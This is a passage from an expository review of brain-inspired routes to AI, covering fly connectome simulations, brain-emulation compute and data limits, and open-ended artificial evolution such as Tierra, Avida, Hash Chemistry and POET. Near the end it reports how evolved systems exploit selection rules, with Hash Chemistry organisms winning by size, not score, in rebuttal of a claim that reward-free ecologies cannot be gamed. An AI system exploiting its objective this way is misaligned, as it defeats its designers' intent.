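*Eigengene reveals invariant global spatial patterns across mouse and fish brain development* (2025) partly addresses the concern about adult data. It reports that one principal component of gene activity, a weighted combination of many genes, keeps the same spatial layout in the mouse brain from embryo to after birth, and that larval zebrafish share this layout. A model in which daughter cells resemble their parent cell can explain the layout, but a model based on signals between neighbouring cells cannot. Brain-wide gradients may therefore come largely from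 cells' ancestry. If so, systems that rely on diffusing morphogens, such as *MorphoNAS*, lack a major source of long-range guidance.

The Connectome-Generating, AI-Generating Algorithm (CONGA), from Cognizant AI Lab, tries to recover a growth process. It is a neural cellular automaton whose cells share a small network, which is trained until the resulting connections resemble axon tracings from mice. The researchers then compared the cells' internal states with gene activity at the same places in the brain. They hope eventually to search for AI designs by evolving programs of this kind, which would limit the search to plausible brain wiring.

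CONGA outperformed a fixed linear model, but only when the researchers limited its size. They take this as a sign that compact growth programs are closer to the biological mechanism. A more ordinary explanation is that limiting a model's size keeps it from overfitting a single dataset. A linear model is also an easy baseline to beat. Even a growth program that reproduced the adult wiring perfectly might not be the one mice use, because many different programs could produce the same wiring. A network with mouse-like wiring also may be no better at learning than any other.

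### How much behaviour a fly's wiring carries

If genomes encode much of an animal's ability, as Zador argues, then the animal's wiring should already hold a good deal of its behaviour. Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*. They used the connectome of one adult female fruit fly, a map of the neurons in its brain and nerve cord and the synapses between them. They turned this map into a network of 172,433 neurons, though the map labels about 6,400 of these as other kinds of cell. The network has 11.75 million connections, made up of 35.7 million synapses.

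Each simulated neuron has a voltage v and an input signal g, which follow

20 dv/dt = −52 − v + g

5 dg/dt = −g,

with time in milliseconds and voltage in millivolts. When v passes −45, the neuron fires and resets to −52. A spike that arrives through n synapses raises g by 0.275n if the sending neuron is excitatory and lowers it by the same amount if it is inhibitory. Because g fades faster than v can respond, a single spike can fire a resting neuron only if it comes through about 160 synapses at once. Usually many inputs have to arrive close together.

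This network uses parameters from an earlier model of the fly brain by Shiu and colleagues and was not trained. They took most of the parameters from existing models and recordings, but chose one, the strength of a synapse, so that sugar would trigger the feeding response.

#### Fifteen pathways

Minnick and colleagues first ran the simulation without a body and stimulated 15 pathways whose role in the animal is known. They wrote down three criteria beforehand: the target neurons had to respond, the response had to match the animal's behaviour, and the response had to disappear in a rewired control network that kept each neuron's number of connections but shuffled its partners.

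Seven pathways passed. For example, sugar-sensing neurons activated the neuron that extends the fly's mouthparts, and bitter-sensing neurons suppressed that response. Neurons that detect approaching objects activated the giant fibre, which triggers an escape jump. Three of the passes are weaker evidence than they look. Shiu and colleagues had set the synapse strength with the sugar response in mind, so that pathway is not an independent test. Two steering pathways passed because leg neurons were more active on the stimulated side. In the simulated body, that activity turns the fly away from the stimulated side, while a real fly turns towards it.

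Four other pathways worked only partly. The giant fibre failed to activate the motor neuron for the jump because the connectome has just 13 chemical synapses between them, 0.5% of the motor neuron's input. In a real fly, gap junctions also join these cells and pass current directly between them. The pathway worked once the researchers added a connection worth 104 synapses on each side. Two other pathways act by reducing activity, so they met the test of a response only when weak random input to all the neurons kept the network from being silent. A command for walking backwards reached leg neurons, but the model cannot represent the direction of a step.

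The last four failed. One supplies only 0.02% of its target's input, and another worked when the researchers doubled the stimulation. A third gave no response at any strength of stimulation, and the fourth responded just as well after rewiring. Among pathways onto a single identified neuron, every pathway that supplies at least 2% of that neuron's input worked at some strength of stimulation, and no pathway that supplies 0.5% or less worked at any strength.

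#### Finding odours

The researchers then connected the network to NeuroMechFly, a physics simulation of a fly's body. Twenty simulated flies, which differed in their random input, each searched nine walled arenas with 32 odour sources in total.

| Condition | Odour sources reached |
|---|---|
| Measured wiring | 95% |
| Rewired control | 18% |
| Mushroom body, a centre for smell and learning, disconnected | 11% |
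| Random walk at the same speed | 7% |
| Recorded leg commands replayed with the senses off | 2% |

A hand-written rule steers the fly, so the large difference between 95% and 18% does not show that the wiring can steer it to an odour. Every 50 milliseconds, the program compares the odour on the fly's left and right and calculates a turn. The network contributes only a multiplier called valence, which is the activity of mushroom-body neurons that favour approach minus the activity of those that favour avoidance. If valence is positive, the fly turns towards the odour. Valence averaged 1.41 with the measured wiring and 0.11 after rewiring.

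When the researchers fixed valence at 1.44 by hand, the damaged flies could find odours again. In an arena with three sources, flies with a disconnected mushroom body went from reaching none to reaching all three, and rewired flies went from an average of 0.10 to 2.55. The measured network's signal already varied little. Across 180 runs, its mushroom body's output averaged between 153.7 and 154.9 spikes per step, so the rule in effect received a constant signal to approach.

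The rewired control therefore failed mainly because smell signals no longer reached the mushroom body. In the one run with full recordings, only 2% of neurons there were active, compared with 77% before rewiring. Carrying smell signals to the mushroom body is still a real property of the measured wiring. The location of the damage matters, because flies with the same number of neurons disconnected at random still reached 2.55 of the three sources on average.

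Simple geometry explains the replay result. The researchers recorded the leg commands from one run and replayed them to a fly that started facing 30° to one side. If the fly repeated its path exactly, it would miss a source 20 millimetres away by 2 × 20 × sin 15°, or about 10 millimetres. To succeed, it had to come within 2.5 millimetres. Flies with working senses succeeded 94% of the time from the same rotated start. Feedback clearly corrected their course, but replayed commands from almost any controller would have failed this test.

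#### Learning to avoid an odour

A real fly learns to avoid an odour when a punishment signal weakens certain synapses in the mushroom body. Minnick and colleagues added a rule of this kind to their simulation. All 20 simulated flies approached the odour before training, and none did afterwards. But the punishment signal had the same effect when no odour was present, so the flies had not learned to associate the odour with punishment.

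The cause was too much activity. Any odour activated about 68% of the model's Kenyon cells, the most numerous neurons in the mushroom body, compared with 5–10% in a real fly, and the activity continued after the odour was gone. The researchers traced this to one class of neurons in an earlier smell centre. In the animal, much of the excitation from these neurons passes through electrical synapses, whereas the model treats all their chemical synapses as fully excitatory. Scaling those synapses to 15% of their strength reduced the share of active Kenyon cells to about 6% for the main test odours. After that, pairing the odour with punishment repelled all 20 flies, while punishment alone left all 20 attracted.

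The study partly supports Zador, because several reflex pathways work in the measured wiring with almost no tuning. Learning needed an added rule and one correction, and navigation depended mostly on an added rule. The connectome also lists every connection separately and comes from an adult with some experience, so it can't show that a short genome-like program would have been enough, or that growing the network has any advantage over copying it.

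### What a wiring map leaves out

Minnick and colleagues note that when researchers measured how signals spread through living *C. elegans* worms, the results differed from what the anatomy predicts. This nematode's connectome was published in 1986, and it has so few neurons that it should be the easiest animal to predict from its wiring.

A typical wiring map leaves out neuromodulators, chemicals that change how whole groups of neurons respond. They can make the same circuit behave differently when an animal is hungry or alarmed. Also missing are gap junctions, which are hard to see in many of the images, and glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells, which affect how neurons work. A snapshot of synapses also doesn't show the plasticity rules by which they change. According to *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), nobody knows how much most of these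 omissions matter, and sensors exist for only a small fraction of the hundreds of neuromodulators.

A brain simulation can lack an important detail that is simple to add. The fly's escape pathway needed a gap junction, but one extra connection in the same simple neuron model could replace it. The overactive smell centre needed one number changed. In both cases, adding missing information about the fly was enough, without a more realistic kind of neuron. This favours simple models, but only for the functions this study tested. Some omissions may be much harder to repair. Neuromodulators, for example, could require a different network for each state of the animal.

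Adding detail to a model also adds parameters, which often cannot be determined from recordings. Two models with different parameter values can produce the same activity under normal conditions but respond differently to a new situation. Neuroscientists distinguish between such models by switching particular neurons on or off and measuring the effect on other neurons.

### How complicated one neuron is

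Beniaguev, Segev and London (2021), in *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, investigated how far a cortical neuron departs from the simple weighted sum that an artificial neuron computes. They took a detailed computer model of a large neuron from rat cortex, sent random spikes to its synapses and recorded when it fired. They then trained artificial networks to predict its output millisecond by millisecond, and needed networks of five to eight layers to predict it well.

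Most of the difficulty came from NMDA receptors, channels that respond strongly only if the membrane around them is already active. They let neighbouring synapses on the same branch reinforce one another, so the effect of an input depends on where and when others arrive. Once the researchers removed these receptors from the model, a network with a single hidden layer could imitate it.

This result is weaker than the claim it is often used to support, that one biological neuron is equivalent to a whole artificial network. The deep network imitated a simulated neuron, not a living cell, and the size of the imitator depends on its design. *The ELM Neuron* (Spieler, Rahaman and colleagues, 2023) matched the same input and output using a unit with several slowly fading memories and fewer than 10,000 trainable parameters, where the deep network had needed millions.

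The difference has a large effect on the computation required. If each parameter takes one multiplication and one addition per millisecond, imitating one neuron with 10,000 parameters takes 2 × 10⁷ operations a second, and imitating 86 billion neurons takes about 1.7 × 10¹⁸. With five million parameters per neuron, the total is 500 times higher. Neither total includes the computation needed for learning.

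Something can be hard to imitate without being useful. A network would also need many parameters to reproduce the exact eddies in a stream, which compute nothing useful. The experiment shows that a neuron can combine its inputs in complicated ways. To find out whether brains depend on this, researchers would have to simplify the neurons in a working circuit and see which abilities the circuit lost.

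### What simulation projects have achieved

Zanichelli and colleagues distinguish a simulation, which only has to match a brain's outputs, from an emulation, which has to produce them through the same internal causes. Most large projects have aimed at something closer to emulation, but none has achieved it for a whole animal.

OpenWorm, a volunteer project that began in 2011, set out to build a complete virtual nematode. Its developers and other groups have modelled the worm's nervous system, muscles and body interacting with a simulated environment. One model, BAAIWorm (Zhao and colleagues, 2024), includes 136 of the worm's 302 neurons and reproduces its zigzag path towards food. Such models reproduce particular behaviours but are still far from simulating a complete worm.

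Lifelike movement can also be misleading, because a trained connection between brain and body can hide how little the wiring contributes. Minnick and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers connected a worm's connectome to a simulated fly's body and trained a decoder to translate the worm's neural activity into leg movements like those of real flies. The body walked like a fly, but the training had supplied the behaviour, since worms have no wiring for controlling six legs.

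The Blue Brain Project started in Switzerland in 2005 under the neuroscientist Henry Markram. It aimed to reconstruct rodent brains in great biological detail, and in 2009 Markram said that reconstructing a human brain might be possible within ten years. The project's best-known paper, *Reconstruction and Simulation of Neocortical Microcircuitry* (Markram and colleagues, 2015), describes a model of about a third of a cubic millimetre of rat cortex, with some 31,000 neurons and 37 million synapses. Because nobody had mapped that tissue synapse by synapse, the researchers inferred its connections from the shapes and densities of the cells.

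The model reproduced a range of laboratory findings without being tuned to each one. It also showed that changing the calcium concentration can switch the circuit between synchronised and irregular activity, which a model without calcium could not show. But it did not include glia or long-term learning, and it was not given a task. The project ended in 2024 without a working simulation of a whole mouse brain.

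In earlier work by the same group, Hill, Markram and colleagues (2012) placed reconstructed neurons at random in a model of rat cortex and recorded where their branches touched by chance. On average, these contacts predicted about three-quarters of the distribution of synapse positions in real tissue. A rule that sets each cell type's shape and location therefore determines much of the local pattern of synapses, as a compact genome would require.

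The Human Brain Project ran from 2013 to 2023 with about €600 million, most of it from the European Union. Markram led it at first, and its central aim was to create the means to simulate a human brain. In 2014 hundreds of neuroscientists signed an open letter objecting to its narrow focus and its management. The project then changed leadership and shifted towards shared tools. It produced detailed brain atlases, simulation software and a European research platform, but no simulated human brain of the kind originally planned.

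These two projects are poor evidence about whether copying biological mechanisms can lead to general intelligence, because neither tested whether its models could learn to solve problems. They do show that detailed simulation needs far more measurement than their founders expected. Human-scale simulations are possible if they don't have to be realistic. Zanichelli and colleagues describe one that ran on 14,000 graphics processors (GPUs), but its detailed wiring could not be based on measurements because no human connectome exists.

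### Computing, memory and missing data

The amount of computation needed to simulate a neuron depends heavily on the level of detail. Zanichelli and colleagues give typical figures in FLOP, each a single arithmetic operation on decimal numbers.

| Neuron model | What it represents | FLOP per simulated millisecond |
|---|---|---|
| Leaky integrate-and-fire | One voltage that leaks and triggers a spike | 4–40 |
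| Izhikevich | A second variable, which allows bursts of spikes | 10–40, or up to thousands for high accuracy |
| Hodgkin–Huxley | Separate channels for sodium, potassium and other currents | A few hundred to well over 1,000 |
| Several Hodgkin–Huxley compartments | Signals within the cell's branches | Rises with the number of compartments |
| Molecular dynamics | Individual atoms | Out of reach even for one neuron over a useful period |

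Modeling a neuron with two to five compartments may be enough for many purposes, though some researchers think it needs hundreds. Synapses far outnumber neurons and often account for most of the computation.

The summary in the web edition of *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) estimates that simulating a whole mouse brain takes 5–10 × 10¹⁵ floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s) and 1–2 terabytes of memory. For a human brain, it estimates about 10¹⁹ FLOP/s and 1,000–3,000 terabytes. The longer edition's estimate for the mouse is only about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. The difference may come from how the program updates synapses. A simple program recalculates every synapse about 10,000 times per simulated second, while an event-driven program updates a synapse only when a spike arrives, which can reduce the computation by a factor of a hundred or more.

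Memory is the harder limit. A leading GPU holds 288 gigabytes, so just storing the current state of a simulated mouse brain would take 4 to 7 of them, and a human brain would take about 3,500 to 10,400. Those processors would also have to exchange signals constantly. Over the past two decades, peak computing speed has risen about threefold every two years, while memory speed has risen only 1.6-fold and the speed of links between chips 1.4-fold. Over 20 years, those rates compound to increases of about 59,000-fold for computing, 110-fold for memory and 29-fold for the links.

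These estimates leave out long-term plasticity, so the networks they describe cannot form lasting memories. They also omit neuromodulators, glia and the computation needed to fit the model to data. A 2008 study by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom gave a range of 10¹⁵ to 10³⁰ FLOP/s for a human brain, depending on the detail required, and neuroscientists still do not know where in that range the true figure lies. An evolutionary search would need computing power on this scale to simulate each candidate brain.

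Zanichelli and colleagues nevertheless consider missing data a more fundamental limit than hardware. Mapping has become much cheaper, falling from about $16,500 per neuron in today's money for the first worm connectome to about $100 in recent work on larval zebrafish. At that price, mapping the 70 million neurons of a mouse brain would still cost $7 billion, and the 86 billion neurons of a human brain $8.6 trillion. Mouse neurons are also harder to trace, and correcting the automatic tracing of one large neuron's local branches takes about 40 hours. A newer AI system called PATHFINDER reportedly speeds up such corrections 84-fold on high-quality images. Even so, Januszewski and Rieger (2026), in *AI-generated synthetic neurons speed up brain mapping*, describe whole mammal brains as far out of reach. A recent map of a male fly, with 166,000 neurons, took years, and a mouse brain is about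 a thousand times larger.

Recording activity is harder still, because it requires a living animal. Researchers have recorded about half the neurons in a worm at once and covered about 80% of a larval zebrafish's brain. These recordings last minutes to hours and typically take 1 to 30 measurements a second, which is too slow to catch many individual spikes. Datasets that combine wiring and activity from the same animal are very rare. One analysis suggests that accurately modeling even the worm from recordings alone would require almost ten times as many recordings as now exist.

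Zanichelli and colleagues therefore recommend concentrating on worms, zebrafish larvae and flies, where researchers can measure wiring, activity and molecules in the same individual and then test which details a model can omit. Engineers who want to copy the brain's mechanisms also need those results, because they currently have no measurements to help them decide which mechanisms to include.

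## Long runs of artificial evolution

An evolutionary search can find useful mechanisms that nobody chose in advance if it runs long enough. Most searches in software improve for a while and then settle on one kind of solution. Since about 1990, artificial life researchers have tried to build a software world where evolution keeps producing new forms, as it does in nature. They needed a test to tell whether they had succeeded.

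### Measuring whether evolution keeps going

Bedau, Snyder and Packard (1998), in *A Classification of Long-Term Evolutionary Dynamics*, based their test on survival. They give every genotype a counter that goes up by one for each time step it exists, and compute three statistics. Diversity is the number of genotypes present. Mean activity is the sum of their counters divided by diversity, so three genotypes with counters at 5, 10 and 15 have a mean activity of 10. New activity counts only genotypes that have just survived long enough to suggest that they are well adapted.

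Researchers run a "neutral shadow" of the artificial world to estimate how long genotypes would last by chance. Births and deaths happen in the shadow at the same moments as in the real run, but the program picks at random which individuals reproduce and which die. If a genotype in the real run lasts longer than chance alone would usually allow, selection has probably preserved it.

| Class | Diversity | New activity | Mean activity | Example |
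|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, no adaptive activity | Bounded | Zero | Zero | Every neutral shadow |
| 2, bounded | Bounded | Positive | Bounded | Echo, at moderate mutation rates |
| 3, unbounded | Unbounded | Positive | Bounded | The fossil record |

Echo, John Holland's world of agents that fight, trade and mate over resources, never got beyond class 2 at any setting. For the fossil record, Bedau and colleagues counted families of species instead of genotypes, using one dataset of 7,111 families and another of 3,358 marine families. The comparison somewhat favours nature. Fossils have no neutral shadow, so the researchers treated every family as well adapted. Recent rocks also yield more fossils than old ones, which exaggerates the growth in diversity.

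Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, define open-endedness by what an observer can predict. The observer watches a system's products up to time t and then predicts the one at a later time T. Let ℓ(t, T) be the error. The system is novel if, for every t and T, some later product T′ is harder to predict:

E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)].

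It is learnable if watching for longer, until t′ instead of t, always makes a given product easier to predict:

E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)].

An open-ended system has to be both novel and learnable to an observer. A television that shows random noise stops being novel once the observer has learned the statistics of the noise, because nothing harder to predict ever appears. Repeatedly switching the television to a new, arbitrary kind of noise restores novelty but removes learnability, because watching earlier channels doesn't help the observer predict the next.

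Whether a system counts as open-ended depends on who observes it and for how long. A person who reads Wikipedia in a sensible order may find it open-ended until they can't remember any more. Hughes and colleagues therefore also allow for systems that are open-ended only up to some time limit.

Zhu and Van Roy (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning*, object that an agent can keep producing novel and learnable behaviour without getting better at anything. They measure how much an agent has to know in order to earn a given reward. If θ stands for the unknown facts about an environment and A for the agent's action, the "bit-equivalent" of an expected reward ρ is

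B_ρ = the smallest I(θ; A) among ways of choosing A that earn at least ρ on average,

where I(θ; A) is the information that the action carries about θ. An environment is open-ended if some agent can keep earning rewards whose bit-equivalent grows in proportion to time.

A machine with 1,000 levers is not open-ended, however large its rewards, because about 10 bits are enough to identify the best lever. Zhu and Van Roy's open-ended example amounts to an endless row of switches. The agent can turn on any number of them, and each adds a hidden amount to the reward. These amounts average −1 with a standard deviation of 1, so only about 16% of the switches help, and turning them on blindly lowers the reward on average. An agent that learned each switch's exact value and used only the good ones would gain an average of 0.083 per switch examined. It would have to examine about 12 more switches for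 each extra point of reward, and there would always be more to examine.

Zhu and Van Roy prove their results only for bandits, simple environments in which one choice has no effect on the next. Their definition also needs a reward, which many artificial worlds lack.

These tests can give different results for the same system. In *Four Steps Toward Open-Ended Evolution*, Maley set out to pass Bedau's test with the simplest model he could. Each square of a 256 × 256 grid holds a "host", a fixed string of 32 bits. "Parasites", also 32 bits long, spread from square to square with occasional mutations, and one parasite displaces another if it matches the host at least as well. As the parasites spread, diversity keeps growing and better matches keep appearing, so the model has unbounded evolutionary activity.

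Maley had to make two allowances. He stopped each run when half the grid was full, because, he argued, life on Earth is also still expanding, and he assumed that new activity would eventually overtake that of the neutral shadow. Even so, he wrote that "no one would be satisfied" with this model as open-ended evolution. Zhu and Van Roy's definition explains why. If a parasite is rewarded for how well it matches its host, 32 bits of information are enough for a perfect match, and it has nothing more to learn about that host.

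A richer world called Geb later passed Bedau's test too, and its developer, Alastair Channon, responded by looking for weaknesses in the test. *Evolved Open-Endedness in Cultural Evolution* (2022) still rates the test as the best method available, but points out that it does not distinguish innovations that build on earlier ones from those that do not. That distinction is essential for anyone hoping to evolve intelligence.

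### Parasites in Tierra, logic in Avida

In Tierra, which the ecologist Thomas Ray built around 1990, the organisms are short computer programs that copy themselves. They compete for memory and processor time, and random errors alter their instructions. Ray wrote no fitness function; programs that copy themselves faster leave more copies.

Ray started with one hand-written ancestor of 80 instructions, which measures its own length, allocates a block of memory and runs a copying procedure. It finds its own parts by searching for short marker patterns. Ray's page on *parasites* shows how a single mutation to a marker can produce one. If one bit changes in instruction 42, the marker for the copying procedure changes from 1100 to 1110, which marks the end of the program. The mutant therefore calculates its length as 45 and copies only its first 45 instructions.

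Its offspring have no copying procedure. But a Tierran program can run a neighbour's code, so they use the copying procedure of any complete program nearby. They reproduce quickly because they are little more than half as long as a complete program. Some hosts then evolved to capture the processor of any parasite that runs their code and use it to copy themselves. According to the companion page, *hyper-parasites*, this can quickly eliminate the parasites. Later came programs that could reproduce only in groups, and cheats that exploited the groups.

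Ray designed none of this, which is the best evidence that evolution in software can produce surprises. But the surprises were a series of ways for the programs to copy themselves at one another's expense.

Avida, a later world of the same type, gives extra processor time to programs that read in numbers and output the result of a logical operation on them. Lenski, Ofria and colleagues (2003), in *The evolutionary origin of complex features*, used it to study how a complex function evolves. The hardest operation they rewarded was EQU, which compares two numbers bit by bit and returns 1 wherever they agree. Avida's programs have only one logical instruction, NAND, and computing EQU takes at least five NANDs with the right data passed between them.

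The researchers also rewarded eight simpler operations, with larger rewards for harder ones. Under this scheme, 23 of 50 populations evolved EQU. When they rewarded only EQU, none of 50 did.

Populations still evolved EQU when the researchers removed the reward for any one of the simpler operations, so no single intermediate step was essential. The first program to perform EQU differed from its parent by only one or two mutations, but it relied on many earlier mutations, some of which were harmful when they first appeared.

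For biology, this result is a strong answer to doubts that small steps can lead to complex features. It is less encouraging for engineers, because the search succeeded only where someone had supplied a series of easier problems leading to the hard one. People could do this for EQU because they already knew how to build it from simpler operations, but nobody has a similar list of steps towards general intelligence.

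### Why these worlds level off

Both worlds eventually stop producing anything much more complex. *An Ecolab Perspective on the Bedau Evolutionary Statistics* notes that Bedau applied his test to several artificial worlds, including Echo and Tierra, and found none with unbounded activity. *Perspectives for Strong Artificial Life* says that adaptive success usually stagnates quickly after a phase of growth.

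The most common explanation is a poor environment. *Open-Ended Artificial Evolution* reports the view that programs in Tierra and Avida adapt rapidly to fairly simple surroundings and then exhaust the opportunities there. Avida rewards a fixed list of operations, and a program that performs them all can improve only in speed. Maley adds that Tierra's programs fill the available space almost at once, whereas most of the sunlight that reaches Earth still goes unused. Apart from the first parasites, Tierra's innovations did not open up unused resources, so new types mostly replaced old ones instead of adding to them.

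A second possible cause is the fixed set of parts. Tierra's programs can rearrange a few dozen machine instructions but never gain a new kind of instruction, while living things went from single molecules to cells and then to bodies made of cells. A small instruction set can in principle express any computation, however complex, but that does not guarantee that a chain of small, useful changes leads to complex programs.

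Selection for complexity may also be too weak. In Tierra, selection often works against complexity because shorter programs take less time to copy. *Open-Ended Artificial Evolution* estimated the complexity of Tierran programs by discounting instructions that could change without altering what the program does. By one of its two measures, the 80-instruction program present at the start scored 70, and no later program listed in the paper scored higher. One program that appeared late in the run had 397 instructions but scored only 34, so most of its length added no complexity.

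Lenski and colleagues' experiment supports the first explanation most directly, because a richer set of rewards was enough to produce a function that otherwise never evolved. It also shows how hard the problem is to escape, since the researchers added the extra rewards themselves.

### Scores that rise and abilities that do not

Hash Chemistry is an attempt to remove the limit on what can evolve. It scores patterns with a hash function, a formula that turns an input of any size into a number that looks random. There is therefore always a larger pattern that might score higher. In *Hash Chemistry*, Horiguchi and Sayama (2026) studied a version on a square grid, where an organism is any group of touching cells. The program picks two occupied cells at random, compares the scores of the groups they belong to, and copies the winner over the loser with some random errors.

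On grids up to 300 cells wide, organisms stayed at two or three cells on average through 20,000 steps, but the number of different patterns kept rising with no clear limit. If cells come in 1,000 types, as in the original version, a row of three cells can take 1,000³ forms, or a billion, so evolution can keep finding new ones for a very long time without making anything larger. This world is therefore open-ended when measured by its count of new patterns, even though its organisms stopped getting larger almost immediately.

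On wider grids, organisms grew much larger instead. At a width of 320, five of ten runs ended with organisms that averaged more than 100 cells, and at 400, seven of ten did. In these runs, a single structure took over about 65% of the grid.

This growth was not a sign of better design. The program chooses contestants by picking cells, so an organism with s of the N occupied cells enters a contest with probability

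1 − (1 − s/N)² ≈ 2s/N.

If 10,000 cells are occupied, a group of 100 takes part in about 2% of contests and a group of three in 0.06%. Large organisms therefore get far more chances to copy themselves, whatever their score. In the runaway worlds, average scores tended to fall as average size rose. The edges of small grids had prevented runaway growth by cutting off growing structures. When Horiguchi and Sayama joined opposite edges so that nothing was cut off, growth ran away in 29 of 30 runs, even on small grids.

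Changing how organisms compete produced more useful variety. In some contests, the two organisms were scored as a pair, so that A could beat B, B could beat C and C could beat A, and no organism could dominate everywhere. Using this scoring in around 40% of contests produced the most distinct patterns. When every contest used it, organisms stayed small, because no pattern was reliably better than another.

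In *Directing Open-Ended Evolution in Artificial Life via Multi-Scale Path Divergence*, Akhtyrchenko, Katsnelson and Ustyuzhanin (2026) steer evolution with an explicit measure of complexity. Their main simulated world is Flow-Lenia, an extension of Lenia. Lenia is a continuous version of Conway's Game of Life in which smooth, creature-like blobs glide around. In Flow-Lenia, the total amount of matter is fixed and the blobs compete for it.

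The measure follows particles that drift with this matter and records how differently they move. If a share p of them moves in one way and the rest in another, the difference is

H = 2p(1 − p)D,

where D is the distance between the two kinds of motion. An even split gives 0.5D and a 90–10 split only 0.18D. The final score, path divergence, reflects how much H changes over time at several time scales. Two groups that always move differently score zero, while groups that split up at staggered moments score highly.

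A search through the rules of Flow-Lenia raised this score above that of comparable random rules in 9 of 10 runs, and a search in a second world, Particle Life++, did so in all 7 runs. However, a search that selects for a score should raise it, and the Flow-Lenia comparison reused the search's starting states and random numbers.

Two further experiments tested whether the score reflects anything beyond what it directly measures. In all ten Flow-Lenia runs, states with more varied particle movement led to more varied futures. The researchers also temporarily divided the world into sealed blocks. This altered the later course of high-scoring worlds more than that of random ones in 8 of 10 runs, which is suggestive but could be chance (p = 0.055). They had planned to show that their worlds are as ecologically rich as those found by neural-network measures of interestingness, but dropped the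 plan because they had no way to measure it.

Neither project tested whether any organism could do something its ancestors could not. Pattern counts, size and path divergence describe a world's outward appearance, and any of them can increase even if the organisms remember nothing, learn nothing and solve no problems. In Avida, by contrast, each rewarded operation is an ability that anyone can check.

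### Evolving the problems along with the solutions

If worlds level off because their environments run out of challenges, the obvious remedy is to let the environments evolve too. Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019), in *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, did this with obstacle courses for a simulated two-legged robot. Each course has its own walker, controlled by a network with 24 inputs, two hidden layers of 40 neurons and 4 outputs, or 2,804 adjustable numbers in all. The first course is flat ground. POET then repeats four steps:

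1. Mutate the courses. Once a walker scores 200 on its course, that course can have offspring, with slightly higher stumps, wider gaps, taller stairs or rougher ground.
2. Filter the offspring. POET tries a walker on each new course and keeps the course only if the score falls between 50 and 300. It gives priority to courses that differ most from earlier ones.
3. Train each walker on its own course. The program tests 512 slightly altered copies of the network and shifts the weights θ towards the copies that did well: θ_new = θ + α · (1/nσ) Σ Eᵢεᵢ. Here εᵢ is the random change that copy i received, Eᵢ its score, n the number of copies, σ the size of the changes and α the learning rate.
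4. Transfer walkers. At intervals, POET tests each walker on all the other courses. A visitor that beats the resident walker replaces it.

The population holds 20 courses, and the oldest make room for new ones.

Transfers helped in ways that were hard to foresee. In one run, the walker on flat ground learned to shuffle in a crouch. A copy of it moved to an offspring course with small stumps, where it kept tripping until it learned to stand up and jump. The upright walker then transferred back to the flat course and replaced the crouching one. After further training it scored 349, while the original gait reached only 309 with the same amount of computation. About half of the roughly 19,000 rounds of transfer tests in each run produced a replacement.

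To find out whether the detour through other courses was necessary, Wang and colleagues trained new walkers from scratch on five courses that POET had created and solved. They ran the same training method five times per course, for up to 16,000 steps each time. A score of 230 counts as success.

| Course | POET | Best of five direct runs |
|---|---|---|
| Wide gaps | Over 230 | 17.9 |
| Rough ground | Over 230 | 39.6 |
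| High stumps | Over 230 | 13.6 |
| Very large steps down | Over 230 | 24.0 |
| Gaps and stumps together | Over 230 | 19.2 |

The penalty for falling is 100 points, so the directly trained walkers learned to go to the first serious obstacle and stand still. Any small change to that behaviour made them fall, and training could not improve on it.

In a second comparison, new walkers trained on a conventional curriculum, with obstacles that grew step by step towards those of the target course. This often worked on the easier targets but fell well short on the harder ones. The curriculum had as many training steps as POET had used on the solution's direct ancestors. That count leaves out the branches that did not contribute to the solution, which POET also had to run because nobody can tell in advance which branches will matter. Each full run took about ten days on 256 processor cores, or some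 61,000 core-hours.

Both comparisons also use courses that POET had already solved, so its perfect record was guaranteed. They show that POET found solutions that direct training missed, but not that it would solve a course someone else had designed, which Wang and colleagues say it cannot guarantee. The fairest experiment reran POET with transfers switched off. Three such runs solved none of the courses in the hardest category, while the normal runs solved many.

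POET therefore produced new abilities, not just a higher complexity score, but they were all for walking over obstacles, and each walker specialized in its own course. Hughes and colleagues expect POET to stop once its walkers can cross every terrain that its few obstacle settings can describe. *Enhanced POET* (2020) delayed that point by generating terrain with a CPPN, which allows far more varied landscapes. But terrain alone creates no selection pressure for language or arithmetic, however long the run.

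### Programmes that aim at general intelligence

In 2019 Jeff Clune, one of POET's designers, proposed what he called AI-generating algorithms, which would automate the whole process of creating AI. In the usual approach, researchers discover the components of intelligence one by one and then have to work out how to combine them. Clune's plan has three pillars: a search for network architectures, a search for learning rules, and the automatic creation of environments to learn in. He thought progress on all three together might be the fastest route to general intelligence, although it would need a great deal of computing power.

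POET automates only the third pillar, since people chose the walker's network and how it learns. Automating all three at once would multiply the computation further, as nesting learning inside evolution already does. Hughes and colleagues suggest that language models could narrow the search by proposing changes and judging which results are interesting.

Pontes-Filho and Nichele's framework concentrates on the other two pillars. Pontes-Filho, Olsen and colleagues (2022) test it in *Towards the Neuroevolution of Low-level Artificial General Intelligence*. They argue that even general intelligence far below the human level needs a body and surroundings that react to what the agent does. Evolution starts with very small spiking neural networks and makes them more complex. Each agent has to learn from scratch while its environment changes, for example when food that was safe becomes harmful.

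Small evolved networks solved all three tasks: foraging for food, imitating logic gates and balancing a pole on a cart. Because the environments change, an agent cannot inherit the right answer, which makes these tasks a better test of learning than fixed ones. However, the researchers evolved networks for each task separately, so the result shows that one method can handle three toy problems, not that one agent can. The *MorphoNAS* experiments found that random networks can often balance a pole without any learning, though they may not be able to when the conditions keep changing.

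*Cultivating Machine Intelligence* (Zare, 2026) makes a more radical proposal, which is to remove tasks altogether. Units would compete for computational energy in an artificial ecology with no reward function. Zare argues that because there would be no reward to exploit, such a system could not follow its instructions literally while defeating their purpose. He predicts that analogical reasoning and intrinsic motivation would emerge unprompted, and cites Tierra and Avida as proof that evolution is as creative in software as in nature.

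The results from Tierra and Avida do not support this. Tierra had no reward function and levelled off, while Avida evolved its most complex function only when simpler ones were rewarded. Hash Chemistry also casts doubt on the safety argument. Its designers meant high scores to win, but its large organisms spread by occupying space. Evolution can exploit any rule that affects which organisms reproduce, whether or not the rule is called a reward.

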